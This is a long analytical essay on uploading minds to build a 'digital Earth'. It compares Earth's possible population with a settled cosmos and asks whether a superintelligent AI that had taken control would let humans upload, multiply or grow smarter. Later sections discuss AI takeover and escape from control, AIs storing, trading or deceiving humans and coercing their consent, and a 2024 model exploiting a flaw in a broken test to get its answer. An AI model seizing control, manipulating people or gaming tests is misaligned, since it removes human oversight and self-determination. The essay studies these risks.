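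Digital and biological people could also conflict over resources. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent, which could satisfy nearly everybody if civilization were rich enough. On Earth alone, humans would need a larger share. If the two groups together were limited to 10^15 watts, 0.01 per cent would give each of ten billion biological people 10 watts, a tenth of the food energy their bodies need. Letting them all live as Americans do today would take about 11 per cent. Digital people could easily spare this, since it would barely reduce how many of them there could be.

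### Would you survive being uploaded?

If uploading killed the people who uploaded, creating a digital Earth would be a disaster for them, even if everyone living there were happy. Current scanning methods destroy the brain. If uploading did too, the emulation would wake up with the original's memories and believe that the procedure had worked, whether or not the original had survived.

On one view, a person continues as long as their memories, character and plans continue in the right way, so a good upload survives. A common objection is that a technician could start two emulations from the same scan, which would be two different people with an equal claim to be you. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from similar cases that having someone continue your mental life may be about as good as ordinary survival, even if that person isn't strictly you and even if there are two of them. On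 other views, you are a particular living organism or a particular brain, and the upload is at best an excellent replacement. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about 54 per cent said that a person who was uploaded would die, and 27 per cent said they would survive.

Whether a subject survives the move to a computer could depend on the method. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* proposes that a subject lasts only as long as each state of a physical process directly produces the next. Replacing the brain piece by piece could preserve this chain, but scanning it, destroying it and starting again from the stored record would break it. To illustrate the difference, the researchers saved the state of a language model, shut the program down and restarted it from the record. In all 12 trials, the restarted model continued exactly as the original would have. This shows, as expected, that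 behaviour can't reveal whether the chain is intact, but it provides no evidence for the more controversial claim that the chain matters.

Someone who wants only that many good lives exist may not care much about the answer, because the same computers could run new people who never had biological brains. But it matters enormously to people already alive. As long as the biosphere remains, nobody has to decide quickly. People who trust the procedure could upload, and others could wait until they were dying and had little to lose.

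## How much of the gap with cosmic expansion would a digital Earth close?

If humanity stays confined to Earth, a digital Earth could replace only a tiny fraction of the lives that other galaxies could have held. How much that matters depends on whether a civilization a trillion times larger is a trillion times better.

### How many stars are within reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most of the galaxies we can see are already too far away for anything sent from Earth to reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe. The reachable galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Spacecraft would reach fewer. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could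 reach 4.1 billion bright galaxies, compared with 760 million at 80 per cent and 116 million at 50 per cent.

The launch would use very little of a mature civilization's resources. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine sending each galaxy a machine of about 30 grams that copies itself from local materials when it arrives. To power the launch, people would turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors, which might take 31 years. The most energy-intensive design, which uses fusion rockets to slow down on arrival, would need six hours of the swarm's output to send two probes to every galaxy in range.

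Four billion galaxies with 10^11 stars each make 4 × 10^20 stars. The true number could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller, depending on how many faint galaxies there are and how fast probes can travel. Alien civilizations might also claim some of the stars first.

### Bostrom's and Newberry's totals

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known estimates of how many people could live among these stars. For biological people, he supposes that a tenth of about 10^20 stars have a planet that settlers could make habitable, and that each planet holds a billion people for a billion years. With lifespans of a century, that makes 10^35 lives. For digital people, he assumes that collectors around each star power 10^47 operations per second, and that each mind needs 10^18 operations per second. If the stars shine for 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years, the total is 10^58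 lives.

These totals imply about 10^28 biological people or 10^49 digital people alive at one time. Bostrom meant the totals to be conservative. For instance, he assumed a billion people per planet, which is far fewer than Earth has now.

Newberry extends his estimates for Earth to larger regions. He scales both populations by the available starlight and again assumes that digital minds are as efficient as the brain.

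| Region | Biological people at one time | Digital people at one time | Biological lives ever | Digital lives ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^19 | 10^23 | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^34 | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Reachable universe | 10^35 | 10^44 | 10^45 | 10^54 |

The table's biological figures seem to contain a slip that its digital figures don't. Digital people outnumber biological people by a factor of 10^4 on Earth and in the Solar System but by 10^9 in the Milky Way, although the minds are the same. Newberry says he multiplied the Solar System's population by the number of stars in the galaxy. That would give 10^30 biological people for the Milky Way and 10^40 for the reachable universe, both 100,000 times the table's figures.

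### Better computers don't change Earth's share

At the Landauer limit, the Sun's light could run about 10^29 minds, so 4 × 10^20 stars like the Sun could run about 5 × 10^49. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but using Ord's estimate of the total starlight, 4 × 10^46 watts, would lower the total by less than a factor of four. The table compares populations alive at one time.

| On or around Earth | In the cosmos | Ratio |
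|---|---|---|
| Biological Earth, 10^10 | Digital, 5 × 10^49 | 2 × 10^-40 |
| Planet converted, 6 × 10^19 | Digital, 5 × 10^49 | 10^-30 |
| Planet dismantled, 10^29 | Digital, 5 × 10^49 | 3 × 10^-21 |
| Planet converted, 6 × 10^19 | Biological, 10^35 (Newberry) | 6 × 10^-16 |

Converting Earth to support digital minds would close about ten of the forty orders of magnitude between a biological Earth and a digital cosmos. Dismantling the planet and using all the Sun's light would close about nine more. The remaining gap would be about twenty-one orders of magnitude, because humanity would be using only one star out of 4 × 10^20.

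A converted Earth's share of the digital cosmos would be 10^-30 however good the computers were. If each mind needs *w* watts, then

Earth's share = (Earth's power ÷ *w*) ÷ (cosmic power ÷ *w*) = Earth's power ÷ cosmic power

and *w* cancels out. An invention that lets Earth hold a thousand times as many people also lets every other star hold a thousand times as many. Newberry's minds use thousands of times as much power as minds at the Landauer limit, but his digital Earth still has 10^-30 of the population of his digital cosmos.

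The figure of ten orders of magnitude out of forty is therefore partly an effect of the hardware. If computers were only as efficient as the brain, a biological Earth would start at about 10^-36 of the digital cosmos, and converting it would recover six orders of magnitude out of thirty-six. With better computers, converting Earth seems to achieve more, but only because the biological Earth starts at a smaller share, while the converted Earth's share stays the same.

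Earth's share is still tiny if measured by matter instead of starlight. Ord puts the total mass and energy of the reachable universe at about 10^53 kilograms. Most of this is dark energy, and 98 per cent of the matter is either dark matter or thin gas between galaxies, which may be impossible to use. The more usable remainder is about 6 × 10^50 kilograms, of which Earth has roughly 10^-26. If humanity would never have left the Milky Way anyway, confinement to Earth would be a smaller loss, but a converted Earth would still have only about 4 × 10^-21 of the available light.

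### Why ten steps out of forty isn't a quarter of the value

Suppose value is proportional to the number of equally good lives. If all the water in Earth's oceans represented the lives in a digital cosmos, a biological Earth would be about ten million molecules. A converted Earth would be a droplet about a seventh of a millimetre across, and a dismantled one would be slightly less than four litres. Converting Earth would close a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale, but almost none of it in value.

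Someone who values lives in proportion to their number and maximises expected value would give up a guaranteed digital Earth for any chance greater than one in 10^30 of the digital cosmos. Such tiny chances raise the same problems as Pascal's mugger, but the calculation shows that, on this view, a digital Earth would offset very little of the loss of cosmic expansion.

A digital Earth would still be enormously valuable in absolute terms, even though its 6 × 10^19 people would be a small fraction of the number cosmic expansion could support. It would hold six billion times as many people as a biological Earth, and someone who thinks each of those lives is good has strong reason to want them, especially once the rest of the universe is lost.

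### When the gap does close

Value might grow more slowly than population. Perhaps the first billion flourishing people matter more than the next billion, because later lives increasingly resemble lives that people have already lived. A simple function that levels off is

V = N ÷ (N + K)

where N is the population and K is the population at which the world achieves half of the greatest possible value. With K at 10^15, a biological Earth scores 0.00001, a converted Earth 0.99998 and the digital cosmos almost exactly 1. Converting the planet would then close practically the whole gap.

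But this depends on K. If K were 10^9, a biological Earth would already score 0.91, so running minds on computers or settling other galaxies could not add much. If K were 10^30, the converted Earth would score only 6 × 10^-11. A digital Earth is both a good substitute for the cosmos and much better than a biological Earth only if K is between about 10^10 and 10^20. There may be reasons to think K is in that range, but they can't include that it makes confinement to Earth look tolerable.

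A bounded function also gives almost no weight to killing a small fraction of a huge population. With K at 10^15, killing ten billion of the 6 × 10^19 people on a converted Earth would lower V by about 3 × 10^-15. Anyone who finds that monstrous can't treat V as a complete measure of value and needs a separate reason to protect people who already exist. And if each additional good life adds less value than the last, while terrible lives always count in full, population growth eventually does more harm than good, and a cosmos full of people might be worse than a well-run Earth.

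Value could also rise without limit but ever more slowly, for example with the logarithm of the population. Gaining ten of the forty orders of magnitude would then close a quarter of the gap, and dismantling the planet would bring that to nearly half. But going from ten people to a hundred would be as great an improvement as going from 10^48 to 10^49, which few people would accept on reflection.

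For someone who cares mainly about people now alive and their cultures, the gap is already small. Ten billion people on a converted Earth would have 17 megawatts each. If they shared the reachable universe instead, each would get about two-fifths of a galaxy, which is hard to imagine one person using. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that neutrality about creating happy people may outweigh even astronomical numbers of potential lives. Even on this view, existing people could lose something by staying on Earth, because the Sun has only about five billion years left while the smallest stars will shine for trillions. Anyone who hoped to live as long as possible would do better with access to other stars.

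The last row of the ratio table assumes instead that a free humanity would have spread through the cosmos but stayed biological. Newberry's estimate of 10^35 gives a ratio of about 10^-15, and the corrected estimate of 10^40 gives about 10^-20. If each habitable planet held a billion people, as Bostrom assumes, a converted Earth would hold about 10^-8 as many people as his biological cosmos, but a digital swarm around the Sun would hold ten times as many as all of his planets combined.

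A digital Earth could close the gap, or even reverse it, but only if people free to settle space rejected digital life everywhere for billions of years while people confined to Earth embraced it. If the settlers rejected it because computers can't be conscious, the digital Earth would be worth nothing either. They might have cultural or religious reasons instead, but settlers who accepted digital minds would have a large advantage over those who didn't. Ord notes that flesh-and-blood humans would find journeys of millions of years particularly difficult, so a civilization that reached other galaxies would probably be digital already.

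### How long Earth could last

The ratios so far compare populations at one moment. The number of lives that ever happen also depends on how long each civilization lasts.

Biological life on Earth is usually expected to last about another billion years. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, which warms Earth and speeds up the reactions between rain and rock that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Eventually too little would remain for most plants. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) finds that this decline could slow and temporarily reverse if the reactions depend only weakly on temperature or strongly on carbon dioxide. Land plants would then survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years before the heat killed them.

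Other recent work supports this. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) found that two processes that could bring the end forward, chemical reactions in the seabed and random changes in how much gas volcanoes release, are unlikely to do so by much. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and also found that the biosphere could last longer than most earlier estimates, partly because some plants thrive on very little carbon dioxide. They add that evolution or technology could extend its life further.

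A sunshade could keep Earth as it is now while the Sun brightens by roughly a tenth every billion years. It would need to block about a tenth of the sunlight after a billion years and nearly half by the end of the Sun's stable life, in about five billion years. The shade could also generate power for computers mounted on it, which could radiate their heat directly into space. After a billion years, the blocked light would amount to about 1.7 × 10^16 watts, 17 times the allowance for computing on a living Earth.

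A converted planet would have no plants to protect, so a brighter Sun would benefit it by supplying more power. Five billion years of sunlight at the present brightness would support about 3 × 10^29 years of digital life, or 3 × 10^27 lives of a century each. That is about 3 × 10^-31 of Bostrom's 10^58 lives. Including time widens the gap slightly, because the stars in his estimate shine for longer than the Sun has left.

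After the Sun fades, stored fuel could support many people briefly or far fewer for a very long time. Ten billion minds at the Landauer limit would need 29 megawatts. If their hardware could last, the deuterium in the oceans would keep them running for about 2 × 10^16 years, thousands of times longer than the smallest stars will burn. Their combined years of life would still be less than a thousandth of what sunlight could support before the Sun fades.

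A person could experience more time by running faster instead of living longer. Someone who ran a thousand times as fast as a biological brain until the Sun faded would experience five trillion years, as much as someone who lived at ordinary speed until many of the smallest stars had burned out. But if a planet is already using all its power, running minds faster doesn't increase the total time experienced, because the planet can support fewer people at the higher speed.

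The universe's lifetime is less certain than it seemed a few years ago. Ord assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant, but two large sky surveys have found signs that it is changing. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits a model to these results in which the universe collapses in about 20 billion years. The Sun would already be dead by then, so Earth would lose only the lives that stored fuel could have supported after the collapse date, less than a thousandth of its total. A cosmic civilization would lose a great deal, because Ord calculates that even light takes 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies.

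The measurements still need confirmation, and they don't necessarily imply a collapse. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes two other possibilities. Dark energy could strengthen again and eventually tear everything apart, or it could fade almost to nothing while the universe expands forever. In the second case, if the gravity of ordinary and dark matter kept slowing the expansion, light from Earth could eventually reach any galaxy. The cosmic endowment would then have no fixed limit, and Earth's share would be smaller still.

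### Continuing risk and empty planets

Multiplying a population by billions of years assumes that nothing kills everyone in that time. Thorstad objects that this hides how safe people would have to be. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving another billion years, they would have to keep the risk of extinction to about two in a million per century or less. Many of the researchers who make these estimates put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent.

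If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, the expected number of future lives over a very long period is roughly

lives per century × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of lives, and at 1 per cent about a hundred. Thorstad applies these risks to several published totals. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth falls to 4 × 10^9 at the higher risk and 10^11 at the lower. The estimate of 10^36 biological lives in the Milky Way falls to 4 × 10^25 and 10^27.

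If the same risk applied to a confined humanity and a cosmic one, it would shrink both totals, so it wouldn't by itself improve Earth's relative position. A civilization spread over many galaxies should be much harder to destroy. Ord notes that its settlements could survive independently, and that after about 150 billion years the expansion of space would prevent a disaster in one group of galaxies from ever reaching another. Thorstad's constant risk therefore fits one planet better than billions of galaxies.

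The most dangerous time for a free humanity might be before it spreads into space. If spreading took ten centuries, each with a 20 per cent risk of failure, humanity would have about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding. That is a terrible risk, but it would reduce the expected size of humanity's cosmic future by a factor of about ten, which would only raise the ratio of a digital Earth to that future from 10^-30 to about 10^-29.

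If humanity stayed on Earth, it could have many more future lives under a custodian than if it kept its freedom. A free population of 10^10, with a 1 per cent risk each century, could expect about 10^12 more lives. If a custodian prevented wars, asteroid impacts and engineered plagues for as long as Graham and colleagues think land plants might survive, the same population would have about 10^17. Some researchers hope that humanity will make its own risk permanently low after a dangerous period, though Thorstad doubts that it will. A custodian could keep the risk low by force.

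But humanity's survival would then depend on one guardian in one place. If the guardian had a one in a thousand chance each century of failing or ceasing to protect people, humanity could expect to last about 100,000 years. A converted Earth would support about 6 × 10^22 lives in that time, compared with 3 × 10^27 if it survived until the Sun faded. A population well below the ceiling would therefore have a good reason to run fast, since people who lived a thousand times as fast could expect 100 million years of experience in the same 100,000 years.

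Thorstad also objects that people may not fill the available space. He cites projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. In space, settlers might spend a thousand years developing each planet before anyone had a reason to move to the next. If stars are about five light years apart, settlement would spread at only half a per cent of the speed of light.

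At that pace, humanity would reach a few thousand galaxies instead of 20 billion, by Ord's rule that the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. A converted Earth would then have around 10^-23 of the cosmic population, which is still negligible. The slow pace also applies to people who move because their planet is crowded. Probes like Armstrong and Sandberg's would set out directly for every galaxy, and a small group with a few hours of the Sun's energy could launch them even if everyone else preferred to stay home.

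Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population estimates, but suggests that a digital population designed to value expansion would be much more likely than humans to approach its maximum size. Ordinary people who uploaded their minds might not want to expand. If ten billion people uploaded and nobody made copies or had children, a converted Earth would still have ten billion people, even if it could hold many more.

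## Would an AI custodian permit it?

People would need their AI custodian's permission to become digital, to multiply, to use all of Earth's energy or matter, and to become more intelligent than humans are now. The AI might grant some of these permissions and refuse others. If it granted only the first, eight billion people could become software but not increase in number, and Earth would remain a living planet with enough power for over forty million times as many.

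Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI deciding what to do with a powerless humanity. The evidence consists of arguments, analogies with how people treat animals and one another, and guessed probabilities, so it is much weaker than the physics behind the population figures.

### What each permission would cost

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, thinks sparing humanity would mainly delay the AI. Space is expanding, so an AI that sets out later reaches fewer galaxies. Moving everyone into shelters would probably delay it by less than a month. Leaving the Earth undamaged, by doing more of the early building in space, would probably delay it by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose less than a billionth of everything it could ever reach if it preserved Earth, and might lose about a trillionth if it kept people only as uploads.

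The table converts these shares into numbers of stars, assuming 4 × 10^20 are within reach, and compares them with the cost of the energy alone.

| What humanity gets | What the AI gives up, in stars |
|---|---|
| A preserved Earth, including the delay | Up to 4 × 10^11 |
| Survival only as uploads, including the delay | About 4 × 10^8 |
| All the Sun's light, once expansion is under way | 1 |
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
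| Power for eight billion minds at the Landauer limit | 6 × 10^-20 |

The total in the last row is about 24 megawatts, because each mind needs roughly 3 milliwatts. A few large wind turbines could supply that. The same people's bodies need 800 gigawatts of food energy, over 30,000 times as much. So the technology that could fill Earth with people would also let a custodian sustain all of humanity on very little power.

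This saving requires very efficient computers. On 2026 chips, each mind would need 625 watts, so eight billion people would need 5 terawatts, six times as much as their bodies get from food. An AI that took over before computers improved might prefer to scan people's brains and store the data until it could run their minds on less power.

Giving humans the Sun's light would take far fewer resources from an AI than preserving Earth. Greenblatt says that giving humans an entire star after a few decades would use a negligible share of the total resources, provided the AI is patient and doesn't especially want nearby ones. One star could power 10^29 digital people. An AI that had already preserved Earth could therefore allow the largest population considered here while giving up almost nothing more, and if it refused, the resources required would probably not be the reason.

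An impatient AI would lose more by waiting. If a month's delay meant losing much more than a millionth of what it valued, a small wish to save people might not be enough to make it wait even briefly. AIs racing one another might also be unwilling to slow down.

### Cheap isn't the same as free

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI won't leave resources to humans just because they are a tiny share of what it has. Earth receives 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can afford it. On this scale, the 24 megawatts for eight billion digital people would be equivalent to about a millionth of a cent. But the argument applies however small the amount is, because an AI with no interest in humans gains nothing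 by giving them power.

Humans probably couldn't buy the sunlight either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs and buns cuts one country's required work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth more than its land. Horses lost their jobs after cars arrived, and feeding them isn't always profitable. Digital humans would need far less upkeep, but an AI could still use their computers to run something better at the work.

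An AI might be too unambitious to want all the sunlight, but Yudkowsky replies that companies would regard a lazy AI as a failure and build a more determined one. His example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that had to break into a computer as a test. The target failed to start because of a fault in the test, so o1 found another flaw, used it to start the target itself and got the answer that way. Persisting at a task is well short of wanting all the sunlight, but the example does suggest that training AI to solve hard problems discourages it from giving up.

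Yudkowsky was answering people who claim that the Solar System is big enough for AIs to leave Earth alone even if they don't care about it. His argument against that claim looks sound. It doesn't show that an AI would care too little about humans to spend the $77, and he says that point needs a separate argument.

### A little concern for what people want

One possible motive is a slight concern for the wishes of existing people. Greenblatt guesses there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared or because others would reward it. He allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be impatient, face competition or never get around to such a minor goal. That leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance that it would keep humans alive. He also sees a 30 per cent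 chance of a much stronger motive, enough for the AI to devote over a thousandth of its resources to the goal, which improves the odds slightly.

People could still die in the takeover itself, or because an AI actively wanted to kill them. His one-in-four chance of extinction includes these dangers too, and he expects about half of the people then alive to die. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

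In later comments he gives a 35 per cent chance that the AI itself would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gives a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if the AI cared about such trades and nobody paid more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one holding would be 84 per cent, close to his original figure, but he agrees that they are correlated. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25 per cent to 35 per cent, while leaving the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. Elsewhere in the discussion he puts the chance of slight kindness at roughly 50 per cent, so these numbers are rough. They are also estimates of survival, and survivors might not be allowed to copy themselves.

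Redwood Research's readers disagree about whether an AI's slight care for humans would have any effect. One argues that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than giving apples 1 per cent of the pantry. An AI might similarly like having humans around and still prefer an extra galaxy every time. Another reader adds that even an AI that gave fixed shares to causes it cared about might have so many causes that humanity's share would be smaller than what the AI would lose by the delay.

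Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, one that doesn't treat the wishes of existing beings as just another option to weigh against others. This is why even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. He thinks AIs could plausibly acquire some of this attitude without much deliberate effort. His critics reply that humans are only one example, and that minds that developed differently could easily lack it. The distinction answers the shopping analogy, but nobody knows whether training would produce this kind of caring.

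An AI with this kind of care would have good reason to let people upload if they wanted to, and to leave them alone if they didn't. It would have less reason to make room for 10^17 people who don't exist yet, unless people already alive asked for them. It might also care about other beings. One reader imagines an AI that values whales and chimpanzees as much as humans, and that AI would be very unlikely to let people convert the planet into computers.

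### Keeping humans for someone else

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them because others cared about them. It could meet aliens who would offer something in exchange for humanity's survival. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which two parties that never communicate each work out what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI might spare humans to show potential partners, or its own future versions, that it could be trusted.

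The buyers would then determine what humans were allowed to do. Some might pay for people to live as they chose. Others might want humanity exactly as it was on the day of the takeover, before millions of years in captivity changed it. The AI wouldn't know at the time of the takeover which buyers existed, so a reader of Redwood Research's notes argues that it would do best to store people or upload them. It could run the uploads later, sell copies to several buyers or even rebuild the Solar System around them. It would lose only the few buyers who would accept nothing but the original life on Earth, continued without interruption.

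This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes trade would produce a flourishing digital Earth, because stored people don't need population growth, sunlight or greater intelligence. Another reader points out that an upload nobody ever restarts is effectively dead, and Greenblatt agrees. But running some uploads takes so few resources that he expects an AI to do it if it has any motive to. He would also be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that those humans considered as bad as death.

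Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, puts much lower odds on humans being sold to aliens. He also asks whether it would count as survival if aliens bought several copies of someone, altered them, or waited billions of years before running them in a zoo. He thinks most versions of this future would include something most people would call death.

An AI could store even less than uploads. Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* says that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. AIs pretending to be humans could form the first society and raise the new people. Nesov accepts that this would preserve a future for humanity while killing everyone now alive.

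### Conservation, or an interest in happy minds

A curious AI might keep humans as a zoo keeps animals. Soares thinks this is about the best that people could expect from a superintelligence that had escaped control. Zoos look after their animals, but they also control breeding and try to keep each species recognisable. An AI that kept humans this way might therefore refuse all four permissions. Uploading people or making them more intelligent would change the species it was trying to preserve. A few thousand people might be enough to preserve the species, and 10^17 people would give the AI little more to study.

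An AI could also value happy minds without caring whether they were human. It might then fill Earth with whichever minds needed the least computing power to feel pleasure. *Losing the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls galaxies full of copies of the smallest such brain a probable tragedy, because they would lack most of what people value. Such an AI might regard a human population as a waste of computers. An AI that valued complicated human lives would be a much better custodian, but it would need far more specific values.

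The same page gives a superintelligence significantly less than a 50 per cent chance of caring about consciousness and an even lower chance of caring about happy experiences, though it presents both figures as guesses. Its main argument is that a powerful AI probably wouldn't need experiences to work efficiently, much as Deep Blue played chess well without feeling pleasure or pain. If the AI has no conscious experiences and doesn't want anyone else to have them, the energy that could power digital humans will go to other things.

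### How well could people live within the limits?

Nesov is much more hopeful about life for any humans the AI decides to keep. He compares its attitude to how people might feel about an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want it to die out or suffer if helping were safe and took almost no resources. Since a superintelligence could provide a good life with so few resources, he sees no reason for it to do the job badly.

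Nesov accepts that scarce resources would limit how intelligent people could become. A given amount of matter can do only so much computation, and there is a limit to how much matter can gather around one star. A human mind might grow enormously using only Earth's resources and still be far less intelligent than the strongest AIs. His argument therefore doesn't entitle people to the Sun, but it does allow them to become digital and multiply, since neither requires more than Earth's resources.

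One of his readers objects that this outcome is a fragile balance, since an AI that valued humans slightly less would let them die out and one that valued them slightly more would give them real power. This is less worrying than it sounds because the two alternatives to extinction require such different amounts of resources. Eight billion uploads at the Landauer limit would use 10^-19 of one star's output, while a serious share of the cosmos would be many galaxies. An AI's concern for humans could therefore vary widely and still lead it to keep them comfortably without sharing power.

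A better objection is that the AI might want humans to exist without wanting the things they want. Soares expects any weak preference about humans to be distorted, so existing people wouldn't be the best way to satisfy it. Nesov gives a good reason not to expect neglect, but an attentive custodian with strange ideas about people could be worse than a neglectful one, because it might provide perfect conditions for lives that nobody had chosen.

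### Could digital humans become a rival?

Even a friendly custodian might worry about its own security. Nesov says AIs would have large advantages over biological people even at the same level of intelligence, because they think faster, learn in parallel and can copy themselves easily. Uploaded humans would gain at least the speed and the ability to copy themselves. Humanity would already have built one superintelligence, and with centuries of thinking time in each calendar year, some uploaded humans might try to build a competing one.

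The custodian would have far more resources than the people on Earth, who would have no hope of winning an open contest over energy. Even a converted Earth would use less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and the AI would have other stars too. Uploading might also make people easier to control, because the custodian would run their hardware. It could read every mind's memory, control how fast the mind ran, pause it, and stop it from sending signals outside. A biological person can hide a laboratory in a cellar, but a digital person would have to keep one on the custodian's computer.

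This reply is convincing if the AI has already secured all effective power, but weaker during or just after a takeover. One of Redwood Research's readers notes that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a rival AI. Such an AI might kill people before it had to decide whether to upload them. Several AIs with roughly equal power could also fear that one of them would recruit the digital humans.

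A secure custodian might still refuse if it cared only slightly about humans. If it would give up at most a billionth of its resources for them, then by the same reasoning it would accept at most about a one in a billion chance of their taking everything from it. Letting people multiply at ordinary human intelligence might meet that standard, since even a huge number of them can't affect anything outside a computer that gives them no access to it. The risk might be too high if they became as intelligent as the software that contains them, because they could find a flaw in it or persuade some part of the AI to help them.

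Permission to become more intelligent is therefore probably the hardest to get. The AI could grant it safely if it could prove that its security had no flaws, but nobody knows whether such a proof is possible for a system this complicated. It could also let people become somewhat more intelligent, up to a limit well below its own level, which would still be an enormous improvement for most people.

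### Would people want it?

Surveys suggest that a sizeable minority would upload, mostly as an alternative to death. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, showed 128 people clips from a television comedy and a video game about uploaded characters. Afterwards, 38 per cent said they would upload if their bodies were dying. In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said they would, and almost twice as many said they wouldn't. The clips may have influenced the answers in the 2024 study, which had no control group.

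Its participants most wanted to be there for their loved ones after death. Their biggest fear was mental abuse or torture, followed by a loss of meaning. They also worried about hackers and about who would own their minds. More people wanted a fixed extension of life than wanted to live forever, some because immortality felt like a prison sentence. The least popular option was living in a virtual world, where digital people would need the fewest resources. Just over half wanted a physical body, which would use far more energy than the mind.

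Income may affect people's willingness to be uploaded. *Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer* (Mikhail, 2023) reports a consumer survey in which 41 per cent of higher-income Americans said they would download their brains onto a computer to live forever. Futurism's *Why are we not surprised?* gives 19 per cent for lower-income Americans in the same survey. People who already have comfortable lives may be keener to prolong them, or may expect better treatment from whoever owns the computer.

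Support for living forever also varies a lot with the wording of the question. In YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?*, 41 per cent of Britons wanted to live forever if they could stop ageing, have their body at its best age and keep their mental abilities, while 42 per cent didn't. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) asked 5,153 British adults whether they would like to live forever if scientists could arrange it, without promising any of those conditions. 19 per cent said yes and 60 per cent said no.

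Fewer people want to copy themselves. Waite and Spencer found that 11 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women would like to clone themselves. This is only a rough guide to attitudes towards copying, because cloning produces a baby, not a second adult with the same memories. But as in Hanson's argument, even a small minority who copied themselves could fill the planet if the custodian let them.

People seem more willing to let others make such choices than to make them. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 249 Swiss adults about freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. About 87 per cent supported the right to choose this, but only 20 per cent were interested in it for themselves. The sample was small and the researchers work for organisations that promote the practice, but the gap is large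 enough to be believable.

Many people have moral objections to uploading. For *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues gave 1,007 people a story about a scientist who decides to let tiny robots move his mind into a computer as his body dies. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval of his decision was 4.6 among people who didn't believe in an afterlife and 3.9 among those who did. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* summarises earlier experiments with 952 people, which found more approval among science-fiction fans and people anxious about death, and less among older people and those who valued purity.

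All of these people were imagining the technology. They might change their minds if friends uploaded and seemed happy, though an upload seeming happy wouldn't prove that the friend had survived. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a survey in which only about half of even cryonicists, who support freezing people for later revival, felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

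### What would consent require?

An AI could get people to agree to uploading by making every alternative worse. A Redwood Research reader describes a choice between death, a limited life in a shelter and a digital life a thousand times as comfortable. Most people might choose the digital life, but the reader calls this ambiguous consent at best, because the AI created the situation. Consent would be real only if people who refused could still have a decent biological life, which a living Earth could easily provide.

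Some AIs might upload people without asking, because they predict those people would agree after a month's thought. Greenblatt's definition of death does not count such cases as death, though he finds them messy. He also thinks an AI that cared about people's wishes would avoid uploading anyone who considered it death, unless there was no better option. Another reader points out that many people, including religious people who expect an afterlife, might prefer an ordinary death to being stored and traded.

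People would also need honest information, and the custodian might be their only source. It could understand consciousness far better than any human and still have a reason to mislead people, since uploads need fewer resources than biological people. A superintelligence could probably persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Letting people decide slowly, talk to one another and consult records from before the takeover would help, but they would still have to trust that the AI hadn't altered the records.

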